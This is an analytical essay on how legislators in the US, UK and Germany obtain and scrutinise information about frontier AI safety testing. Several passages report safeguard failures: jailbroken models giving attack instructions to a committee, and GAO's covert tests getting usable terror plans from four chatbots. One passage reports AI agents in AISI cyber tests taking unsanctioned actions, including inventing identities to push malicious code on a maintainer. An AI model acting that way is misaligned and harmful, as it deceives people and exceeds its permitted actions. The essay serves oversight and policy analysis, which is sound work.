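Members of Congress received more information in private. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff on their newest models for cybersecurity work. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, the companies discussed Chinese attempts to copy American models and the risks to critical infrastructure. OpenAI also briefed several other House and Senate committees that week.

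At another briefing the same week, committee members watched jailbroken models generate instructions for carrying out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters that the experience was "very scary" and that AI needed guardrails. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, told them he was alarmed that most of the tools were easy to obtain, and said Congress was "light years behind".

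On 13 May Anthropic gave the committee a live demonstration of Mythos, which was not yet on general release. Logan Graham, from the team that looks for dangerous abilities in Anthropic's models, led the session with Josh Tilstra from the company's national security policy team. A committee aide told reporters that members saw the model find and reason through software vulnerabilities.

Several of the members with the most responsibility for the subject missed the briefing. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the absent members included the committee's top Democrat, Bennie Thompson, the cybersecurity subcommittee's chair, Ogles, and its ranking member, Delia Ramirez, whose staff were to brief her afterwards. Committee Democrats asked Anthropic for another briefing, this time classified, and Ogles planned the hearing that took place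 on 4 June.

Those present asked how the United States could keep its lead in computing power and whether federal agencies were using Mythos. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* reports that they also discussed safeguards and the risks to water systems. The accounts mention no questions about how often the model succeeded or what Anthropic's own evaluations had found. The aide concluded that federal agencies urgently needed access to the most advanced American models. That may well be right, but it also suited Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department and wanted the government as a customer.

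Warner, a senior member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Politico that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had briefed him and the committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, on Mythos. A briefing from an agency that uses the model is probably more independent than one from its maker. Warner gave no details, so it is not publicly known whether Rudd presented test results.

After the Hugging Face attack, Ogles and Ramirez jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter of 31 July, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they expressed concern that OpenAI had failed to detect its agents' activity in real time. They set no date for the briefing and requested no documents. OpenAI later mentioned dozens of meetings with members, which may have included this briefing, but neither side seems to have published an account of it. Ramirez was able to request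 the briefing on equal terms with the chairman. In a closed briefing open to the whole committee, minority members can usually ask their own questions, and members have less reason to make speeches because there are no cameras.

### What a demonstration leaves out

A live demonstration can prove that a model has a particular capability. Members who watched Mythos work through a real vulnerability no longer had to rely on Anthropic's description, and someone with no technical background could grasp the danger in a few minutes. This is useful to a committee that has to decide how urgently to act.

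A live demonstration is a single run on a task that the presenter chose. If a model finds a software flaw while members watch, it might succeed at 90% of such tasks, or it might succeed at only 5% and the company picked one it knew would work. Members also cannot tell whether staff had prepared the software, how much help the model had received beforehand or whether its safeguards were on. They could answer these questions from the underlying records, including those of failed attempts.

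Demonstrations are even weaker evidence of safety. A model that refuses a dangerous request in front of a committee may comply when someone words it differently, and it takes many attempts to learn how often that happens. The jailbreak briefing avoided this problem by showing failures, since one harmful answer proves that a safeguard can fail. But the press accounts leave out which models were shown and how many attempts the presenters needed, so members could not easily have used the results to pressure a particular company.

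Members could get more from such a session by asking the company in advance to let an expert on the committee's staff choose the task from a list on the day, and to bring its success rate on the whole list. They could also ask to see a log of a failed run. The company would not have to publish anything, and it should find it fairly easy to agree if it is confident in its results.

### What members can do with a secret

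What members may repeat depends on the type of briefing. House members swear an oath not to disclose classified information without authorisation, and a senator who reveals the Senate's confidential business risks expulsion. The constitutional protection for official proceedings covered Senator Mike Gravel when he read from the secret Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting in 1971. But it does not stop a chamber from punishing its members, or an agency from giving them less information in future.

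An unclassified closed briefing has looser rules than a classified one. Pfluger and Ogles could speak to reporters because no law required them to keep quiet. The company and the committee agree on the limits, and the company may stop offering briefings if a member breaks them. These sessions often produce no transcript, and the speakers are usually not under oath. If a company's account later proves wrong, a member may have only an aide's notes as evidence of what the company said.

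Secrecy does have advantages for the minority. In a closed briefing, a company can show an unreleased model or discuss an unpatched flaw that it could not describe at a public hearing. An agency can explain how it reached a decision such as the June order against Anthropic. Members can then ask better-informed questions in public, as long as they don't reveal what they heard.

The main drawback of closed briefings is that legislators often cannot have the information checked. In 2003, the White House told Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, about a secret NSA surveillance programme. Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he could not fully evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff. He could do little more than keep a sealed copy of the letter until the press revealed the programme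 more than two years later.

A minority member shown a classified AI benchmark would be in a similar position. Few congressional staff have both a security clearance and experience testing frontier models, and the member could not take the results to METR or a university. The administration could still truthfully tell critics that it had briefed Congress. Some members avoid classified briefings for this reason, preferring to stay free to discuss what they can learn elsewhere.

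Warner and the other four senators therefore had good reason to ask for an unclassified answer first. A list of the models tested, the type of risk and whether each model passed would reveal very little to an attacker. If that list were public, a member could ask the audit office or a committee's cleared staff to examine the classified details, and other members would at least know that those details existed.

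## Tests run by a legislature's own audit office

A member of Congress who cannot judge a developer's evidence can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to collect its own. GAO audits federal programmes and investigates for Congress, and its staff include computer scientists and undercover investigators. In 2026 it tested four popular AI chatbots without telling the companies that make them. The senator who requested the work was in the minority and did not need the majority's permission.

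### How a member requests a study

The member writes to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. Under its 2017 protocols, GAO normally accepts or declines the request within 10 business days and explains any refusal. It considers its legal authority, the cost, its backlog and whether another body is already investigating. If GAO accepts, its staff meet the member's staff to discuss the questions. Designing the study takes about three months, according to GAO's *The Report Process*. The member can ask for preliminary findings at any point, sees the draft when it goes out for comment, and can delay publication of the final report by up to 30 days.

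GAO gives first priority to studies that Congress has mandated, then to requests from party and committee leaders, and last to requests from other members, for which it rarely has staff left. Ranking members count as committee leaders, even on subcommittees, so their requests have the same priority as a chair's. As a ranking member, Delia Ramirez could have requested a study of AI security on the same day in June that her subcommittee's Republican chairman was choosing who spoke. A member without such a post can join someone else's request if the original requester agrees.

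Majority members use the same procedure. In a March 2026 letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Republican subcommittee chairman August Pfluger asked GAO how violent extremists use AI and how federal agencies work with technology companies to stop them.

GAO's equal treatment of ranking members is a policy, not a legal right. The *United States Code* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2023) requires GAO to investigate when either chamber or certain committees order it to, but those provisions do not mention ranking members. A new Comptroller General could therefore change the policy, and the position was held by an acting official when Pfluger wrote to GAO. The president nominates a permanent Comptroller General for a 15-year term from candidates chosen by a bipartisan congressional commission, and the Senate confirms the choice. The majority also has a lot of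 influence over GAO's budget. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting it by about half, but Congress did not adopt the cut.

### The covert tests of 2026

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the chatbot study as ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, according to MeriTalk (2026). That committee cannot send bills to the floor. Hassan wanted to know how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy. GAO worked on the study from December 2025 to October 2026 and ran the tests in the spring.

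GAO had long used covert tests, but mostly on the government. Its 2007 testimony, *Use of Covert Testing to Identify Security Vulnerabilities*, describes a team that looked for weaknesses in executive agencies. Testing commercial products was a departure, but GAO did not need the companies' consent because anyone can open an account with a chatbot.

GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about causing mass casualties with an explosive device, and the other two to one about causing economic harm by attacking the electrical grid. All four platforms at times refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. Investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that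 all four suggested specific locations and three suggested when to attack.

Investigators then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them "largely viable". They also found mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event, according to International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO modified some checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. It concluded that the success of a real attack would depend on more than the information the chatbots supplied.

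The companies reacted inconsistently to suspicious conversations. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

GAO dated the report 16 October and released it on 18 November. The 33-day gap suggests that Hassan used the option to delay publication, which pushed the release past the midterm elections. The public version leaves out the prompts, the methods investigators used to get past the safeguards, and the names of the platforms behind each set of results.

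### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also made the most serious criticisms of the method.

Anthropic objected to comparing platforms that had faced different scenarios. GAO agreed that its tests did not support such comparisons, captured a single point in time and included too few trials for statistical significance. Even if investigators normally succeeded only half the time, they would get four successes out of four once in every 16 sets of four tests. Like the jailbreak briefing in April, the tests therefore do not establish the failure rate.

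Anthropic also pointed out that GAO had not compared the chatbots with ordinary research. That comparison is needed to measure "uplift", meaning how much more a person could do with a chatbot than without one. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the study's scope. Yet it still drew a conclusion about speed. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes GAO as writing that the details were "not novel", but that plans which could have taken weeks or months took hours with AI. That may well be true, but it is the investigators' unmeasured judgement.

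OpenAI's main complaint was that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators'. The investigators had put the plans together using outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots' answers. GAO referred OpenAI to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack. Both points are fair, because the safeguards failed but readers cannot tell how far someone without the investigators' experience would have got.

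OpenAI also reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and identified three that fell short of its policies. GAO's Kevin Walsh said one company had made a similar argument, that about a third of more than 300 prompts had led to refusals, a third to safer alternatives and a third to harmless answers. Walsh was unimpressed because investigators had still obtained what they wanted. He is right to care more about the few failures than the average for this type of risk, since an attacker can ignore hundreds of unhelpful answers.

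When OpenAI put the same requests to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the model generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a new covert test would be, because OpenAI ran the check itself and a real attacker would respond to a refusal by trying something else. GAO could check whether the current versions are safer by giving its investigators the same 12 hours with them.

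Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, replied that its moderation varies by account type, and that GAO's paid, US-based accounts carried a lower risk than free or foreign ones. Of the four replies, this one may help legislators most, because it includes some information about how a company's safeguards work. It is not very reassuring, since a would-be attacker in the United States can also pay for a subscription.

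### What GAO can and cannot reach

A covert test examines the whole product as customers use it, including any filters and account monitoring the company has added to the model. The company cannot prepare for the test or decide which results to publish. Hassan therefore got new information about four developers at once, which none of the letters to OpenAI had achieved.

But GAO can run such a test only on products it can access as a customer. No investigator could have opened an account for the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. GAO's chatbot test also could not show whether the developers already knew about the weaknesses, what their own evaluations had found or why they had released the products anyway. Those answers are in the companies' internal records.

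Federal agencies must give GAO the information it requires about their activities, and GAO can sue an agency that refuses, according to the text from the U.S. Government Publishing Office. A ranking member could ask GAO to use these powers to review CAISI's unpublished tests. This might work better than a demand under the seven-member rule, because GAO has its own auditors and lawyers. However, GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence, which might include some of the NSA's work.

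GAO's right to sue has also proved weak against the White House. In 2001 two Democratic ranking members in the House asked it to investigate Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. Cheney refused to hand over the records, GAO sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2002. The judge found that the Comptroller General lacked standing, noting that Congress had not issued a subpoena or expressed support for the lawsuit. GAO did not appeal. A ranking member can start a study alone, but may need the majority's support if the executive branch refuses to cooperate.

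GAO has no general right to the records of private companies. It can subpoena records only if a law or an agreement with the company already gives it access to them. Many federal contractors must let GAO examine records directly related to their contracts, but a developer could argue that this does not cover its general safety evaluations. GAO relied on what eight developers chose to tell it in interviews for an earlier study of generative AI, covered in Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*.

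Congress could pass a law giving GAO access to frontier developers' records, which would let it compare a system card with the underlying test logs. The pandemic relief law of 2020 gave GAO similar access to records about federal pandemic assistance, including those of private entities that received it.

GAO's own records of the chatbot tests are easier to get. Once a report is public, the protocols allow any member who asks in writing to examine GAO's working papers at its offices, subject to legal and privacy restrictions. GAO might resist showing the most dangerous material, but it could still let a member see which platform produced which results and how much the investigators had contributed to them. The member could then question each company about its own failures, and a technically trained aide could check OpenAI's complaint. A minority member has few other realistic ways to see underlying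 records.

### Hassan's planned hearings

GAO reports usually include recommendations to agencies, which GAO then tracks. This one has none because it concerns private products, so any follow-up depends on Congress. Hassan, who is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January, has promised that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks to national security and critical infrastructure.

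In an NHPR interview, *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), Hassan proposed barring companies from releasing a model until they show that its safeguards would prevent this type of misuse. She also wants companies to tell law enforcement about people who try to misuse their models. Democrats plan to combine their committees' work into a single AI bill.

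Hassan has sometimes overstated the results. She told NHPR that each of the four platforms had given instructions for building a bomb, but GAO had assigned only two of them to that scenario. She also said that a terrorist could get a concrete plan in under 12 hours, without mentioning GAO's warning that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The main finding is serious, and a company could use such errors to distract from it.

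The proposed law would also be hard to apply in practice, because GAO showed that safeguards can fail against determined testers and no developer can prove that its own never will. A workable rule would have to specify how long testers should try, how skilled they should be and how many failures are acceptable. Hassan could ask GAO to help design such a test. She could also ask it to repeat the spring tests before the hearing, although on its usual timetable GAO is unlikely to finish by January.

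As chair, Hassan will be able to do more with the report than she could when she requested it. GAO's protocols require requests for its testimony to come from a committee or subcommittee chair, so a ranking member can start a study but cannot call GAO staff to explain it at a hearing. A chair can also seek information from the companies. The most useful request might be for each company's records of the accounts GAO's investigators used, including whether and when its monitoring detected the investigators and how staff responded. GAO could not determine this from outside, and the companies should be able to find the accounts with GAO's help.

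### Research offices

Most members need technical help long before they are ready to request an audit. The Congressional Research Service answers confidential questions from any member, regardless of party or seniority. Its analysts could explain a system card to a minority-party member, help draft questions or suggest which records to request. But they are not allowed to conduct audits or field investigations, according to the service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), and they do not recommend policies.

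Congress used to have a more specialised adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to study the effects of new technologies. The office was overseen by a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The board could issue subpoenas by majority vote, so neither party could do so alone. The office's staff worked with outside experts on long reports, usually at the request of committee chairs, who could also forward requests from ranking members. Republicans stopped funding the office in 1995, after winning control of Congress. The law that created it remains in force, so Congress could revive it by funding it again.

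GAO has since taken over part of that work. Its technology assessment team began a study of AI and cybersecurity in May 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, an entry in the database of EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology offices. GAO also has a 15-person Innovation Lab and assigns senior officials as "ambassadors" to members who do not lead committees or subcommittees. None of these is a permanent laboratory for testing frontier models.

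The British Parliament has had a Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology since 1989. It writes short, peer-reviewed briefings for both Houses, and a board of MPs, peers and outside experts oversees its choice of topics. The briefings are public and useful to opposition members, but the office does not test models and cannot demand a developer's records. An MP also cannot start an investigation as Hassan did, because the head of Britain's National Audit Office decides what it examines.

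## Questions and select committees in the United Kingdom

British MPs can ask the responsible minister about AISI's tests in written questions, or question ministers and AISI staff in person through select committees. In 2026 they did both, and learned more about which developers let AISI test their models than about what the tests found.

### Written questions

Any member of either House who is not a minister can submit written questions. MPs can ask as many ordinary ones as they like, and departments aim to answer within about a week. An MP who needs a faster answer can name the day for it, on up to five questions a day. Clerks check that each question concerns something the government is responsible for. Civil servants usually draft the answer, the minister approves it, and Parliament publishes it.

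Ministers have to reply to parliamentary questions, but they can decline to give the information. Under the Ministerial Code, they should be as open as possible and refuse only when disclosure would not be in the public interest. They most often cite national security or commercial confidentiality. They can also refuse if finding the answer would cost more than £850.

An MP can do little about a refusal. The Speaker does not judge the quality of answers, and British courts, unlike Germany's constitutional court, will not order a minister to give a better one. The MP can complain to the Commons Procedure Committee, which monitors answers. Asking the same question again normally means waiting three months. A request under the Freedom of Information Act, which anyone can make, is slower, but if the department refuses, the MP can appeal to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure.

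### The answer of 14 January 2026

In early January 2026 a member noted that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The AI minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI is testing or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where possible.

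The security argument is weak because the question was about models already on sale, and an attacker gains nothing from knowing whether AISI saw them before release. The commercial argument is a little stronger, because a "no" would have embarrassed a company that AISI needed to keep on good terms with. But legislators need to know whether companies cooperate in order to judge a voluntary system.

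The government was more forthcoming on other occasions.

| Date | Setting | What the government disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Written answer | AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023, some before release and some after |
| 14 January 2026 | Written answer | Nothing about the four companies |
| 5 March 2026 | Written answer | Nothing about AISI's assessment of xAI's Grok |
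| 27 March 2026 | Written answer | OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed flaws that AISI found before release |
| April 2026 | Public statement | AISI had tested Claude Mythos, which completed its simulated cyberattack |
| 16 June 2026 | House of Lords | AISI had access to Mythos and Fable before release |
| 8 July 2026 | Select committee | Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI early access to their recent core models |

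The figure of 30 models comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), an answer about whether testing should be compulsory. It shows that AISI was busy, but not which companies took part or how many of the tests came early enough to change a release. When a member asked what information the government held on AISI's assessment of Grok, Narayan (2026) repeated the "running commentary" line. Three weeks later, Narayan (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic in reply to a question about critical infrastructure that had mentioned neither company.

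In April, Narayan also gave a test result. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reports that he called Mythos the most capable model AISI had ever evaluated for cyber, and said it was the first to complete the institute's cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into. He later clarified that the range represented a corporate network. In June, a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

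Ministers therefore seem to have named companies when the news reflected well on AISI and cited sensitivity when the answer might have exposed a gap, though there are too few answers to be sure. By July they had largely answered the January question for OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for xAI or Meta. According to Westminster Brief, a minister said in May that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, but engaging with a company could mean much less than testing its model.

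### How select committees work

The July disclosure came from a hearing. Most departments have a select committee of backbench MPs that examines the department's spending, administration and policy. The parties share the seats in proportion to their strength in the Commons. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

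The parties also divide the chairs among themselves, and since 2010 the whole House has elected most chairs by secret ballot. These chairs do not owe their jobs to a party leader, so they can risk annoying ministers. Labour MPs chair the two committees that have done the most on AI safety, Liam Byrne at Business and Chi Onwurah at Science, Innovation and Technology. Opposition members can question every witness and propose changes to a report, but they need Labour votes to summon anyone.

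Committees have the power to send for persons, papers and records. They nearly always invite a witness first, and can issue a formal summons if the witness declines. If the witness still refuses, the committee can only report the matter to the House, which has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned a non-member since 1880. Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union, ignored a summons in 2018. The House found him in contempt and admonished him in 2019, and a few months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

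Enforcement is even weaker against American developers because a summons has no force abroad. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee in 2018. Later that year, the committee obtained internal Facebook documents by ordering an American businessman who had copies to hand them over while he was visiting London. Parliament could obtain an AI company's records in the same way, but a committee could hardly rely on such an opportunity.

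Ministers should be easier to reach, although a committee cannot formally order them to attend or a secretary of state to produce papers. It relies on political pressure, which often works. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence session* (2025), the government commissioned an internal review of public-sector data breaches and published it about two years later, only after Onwurah asked for it.

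Government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules covers what civil servants may tell committees. Officials give evidence on behalf of their minister, who can decide which official attends. They should be helpful but should not reveal their advice to ministers, and they can ask to give sensitive material in confidence. The Commons has never formally accepted these rules. AISI's staff are also bound by strict non-disclosure agreements, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint. AISI's director might therefore be unable to tell a public hearing why a model failed a test, even if they know the reason.

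### The request to meet AISI

Byrne's committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee, spent the first half of 2026 on an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. On 8 July it questioned Narayan and two other ministers in what Byrne called the inquiry's final panel. Two of the seven MPs present came from opposition parties, according to the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan told the committee about AISI's early access to models and did not rule out a testing law.

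That month the committee also asked to meet AISI, but got no confirmation until September. AISI then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He wrote that the committee needed the meeting to finish its inquiry, and asked for a date when Parliament was sitting and a reply by 15 September. He sent a copy to Narayan.

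Some circumstances count in AISI's favour, though they don't explain why nobody could confirm a date for almost two months. The Commons was in recess for much of the period, so a prompt reply might not have led to a much earlier meeting. AISI also had an unusually difficult summer. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in its own cybersecurity tests took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. In late August, the institute was testing GPT-6 Astra before its release. The July incidents also gave MPs more reason to want the meeting.

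De Zoete wrote to Byrne in September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes passages about access to models but none about the delay. De Zoete confirmed that AISI had tested Astra, said AISI was in daily conversation with companies including Anthropic, and described its arrangements with the major developers as long-standing. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that he welcomed the committee's planned hearing on AI security and looked forward to meeting the committee in October.

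Other bodies answered committees faster that summer, though a letter is easier to arrange than a meeting. The chair of the Treasury Committee wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier models on 25 June (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026) and received a reply dated 16 July (National Cyber Security Centre, 2026). Onwurah wrote to the government on 4 September about AI safety and about the chair of a public research agency who was joining Anthropic. The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied on 18 September, the day of Onwurah's deadline, with a detailed answer about the appointment, but left the safety questions for Narayan to answer separately.

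### The hearing of 13 October

De Zoete gave evidence in public on 13 October, about three months after the committee's first request. It is not publicly known whether the committee also got the meeting it originally requested. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels of about an hour each. Four researchers appeared first, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had testified to the US Senate two weeks earlier, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta came next. De Zoete appeared last, with the Cabinet Office's most senior civil servant and a director general from the business department.

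This order was well chosen because MPs could put the critics' evidence to the companies and then ask AISI about both. The committee had also asked the companies for written answers beforehand, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. All four companies sent someone, which Senator Hawley had not achieved in September, but they sent policy executives rather than the people who run safety tests. Anthropic's representative, Lord Booth-Smith, sits in the House of Lords, and a Commons committee cannot summon peers.

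OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon made the most concrete statement about a model when he said the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told* quotes him as saying that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment. He offered this as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, and it is fairly good evidence because cancelling a release is expensive. But MPs would need the refusal rates and OpenAI's threshold to know how close the decision was.

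OpenAI and Anthropic also told the committee how they would respond if AISI or the intelligence agencies found a model dangerous. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Duff Gordon said OpenAI could halt the model's training or deployment, and Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw it if the evidence was convincing. Both added that they do not always control models running on other companies' systems. MPs can quote these promises to the companies later, but the promises matter little if AISI never gets to test the model.

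In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said the officials had admitted that the government had still not decided how or when to act. The admission was useful, but it concerned policy rather than AISI's test results.

### AISI's access to models

The committee's report of 18 November found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to new models before release. MPs had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. In December 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government had secured a "landmark agreement" on testing before release (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). By May 2024 the committee had found that AISI could not get some developers' models. It called on the next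 government to name any developer that refused access and publish the developer's reasons (Rowe, *MPs on AI*, 2024).

The committee's Conservative chair, Greg Clark, was criticising his own party's policy, which shows that members of the governing party can provide real scrutiny. But the report came out just before a general election, and a different government had to respond to it. Narayan's "running commentary" answer of January 2026 was nearly the opposite of what the committee had recommended.

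AISI gained better access after 2024 and published more. In December 2025 it released its first report on trends in frontier AI. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI could get around the safeguards of every system it tested, but that finding a universal jailbreak now took several hours instead of minutes. Trends like this are useful background for drafting a law, but they do not help a member find out whether a particular company released a model too early.

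Access became less certain in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. De Zoete told Byrne that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models first.

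When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the Mythos report at Prime Minister's Questions, Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to reduce them. In the reply, quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, he did not say whether AISI had lost access.

In October, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name all of them. He also conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model.

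Byrne's committee wants Parliament to change that. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises its proposals, which include a regulator separate from AISI that could require independent checks of safety claims and block a release. The government normally replies to a committee's report within two months and does not have to agree. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has already argued that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it made testing compulsory, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Developers could indeed keep new models out of a fairly small market, but the September episode showed that Britain can also lose access without passing any law.

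The government does sometimes release AISI's views voluntarily. On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the select committee chairs, and read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, AISI believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The government published the letter the same day. The passages Burnham read contained conclusions but no test results, and he had chosen what to share.

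### The humble address

The House of Commons as a whole can demand papers that a select committee cannot. It does this by passing a humble address, a motion that asks the King to direct ministers to lay particular documents before the House. The House regards the address as binding and can hold ministers in contempt if they ignore it.

The opposition can easily force a vote on a motion, because opposition parties choose the subject of debate on 20 days in each parliamentary session, 17 of which go to the largest of them. Winning the vote is much harder, but an opposition can do it when the government has no majority or when enough government MPs rebel. Ministers who expect to lose may let the motion pass without opposing it.

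Labour used the procedure effectively in opposition. In November 2018, when Theresa May led a minority government, the House demanded the full legal advice on the deal to leave the European Union. Ministers published only a summary, so the House voted by 311 to 293 to hold them in contempt, and they released the advice the next day. An address in September 2019 was less successful, as Boris Johnson's government published its plans for leaving without a deal but refused to hand over advisers' private messages.

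An opposition can also succeed against a government with a large majority. In February 2026 the Conservatives demanded papers on Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington, and many Labour MPs were angry enough about it to make a government defeat possible. The Independent's *Senior government figures forced to hand over private messages with Mandelson* reports that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, backed down and let Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, decide what to keep secret on national security grounds. The committee told ministers to give "a clear and logical rationale" for anything they wanted to withhold.

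The same arrangement could work for AISI's test reports. An address could cover any document the government holds, including AISI's agreements with developers, and a cross-party group could remove the dangerous details before publication. An address could not obtain records that only the developers have, and it might make them less willing to cooperate with AISI.

No party appears to have tried this. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in 2024, so roughly 80 of its MPs would have to vote with a united opposition, and AI testing has caused far less anger than Mandelson did. An opposition party would have a better chance with a modest request, such as a list of the models AISI has tested, the dates, and the developers that refused. Labour MPs could support that without endangering anyone's secrets, and it would give Parliament what the science committee asked for in 2024.

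## Minority rights in the German Bundestag and the European Parliament

Unlike British MPs, opposition members in Germany can sue the government over an inadequate answer to their questions, and some have won. But the German government knows little about frontier models, which is the main obstacle to getting information about them this way. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order developers to hand over test results, but members of the European Parliament have only weak rights to see what it receives.

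### The minor interpellation

The main tool of German opposition members is the minor interpellation (*Kleine Anfrage*), a list of written questions to the federal government. Any parliamentary group or 5% of the members (32 of the 630 elected in February 2025) can submit one, and the majority cannot block it. The government is supposed to reply within 14 days but can get an extension, and the Bundestag publishes the reply with the questions. A member acting alone can ask up to four written questions a month and should get answers within a week.

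The German government has a duty to answer questions from members of the Bundestag. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, does not mention this duty, but the Federal Constitutional Court derives it from members' role as representatives of the people, because they cannot hold a government to account without information. The government can still refuse to discuss matters outside its responsibility, reveal unfinished cabinet deliberations or do an unreasonable amount of work. It can also withhold information if disclosure would endanger the welfare of the state or violate someone's fundamental rights, which can protect a company's trade secrets. It has to explain a refusal, and the Court can review the explanation.

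The ruling that matters most for AI testing came in 2017, when the Court found that the government had wrongly withheld answers to Green members' questions about bank supervision and the state-owned railway, Deutsche Bahn. It held that the government must make a reasonable effort to find information it does not already have, and that a confidentiality clause in a contract does not by itself justify withholding an answer. If a German institute tested models under non-disclosure agreements like those that bind AISI's staff, ministers who refused to answer questions about the tests would still have to show that answering would harm something the constitution protects.

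Going to court is slow. The Greens asked the railway questions in 2010 and waited about seven years for a ruling. Konstantin Kuhle, a Free Democrat who asked in 2020 how many domestic intelligence officers worked abroad, won his case in December 2022. The rulings probably help later questioners more than the members who sued, because officials know that a court may check their reasons for refusing to answer.

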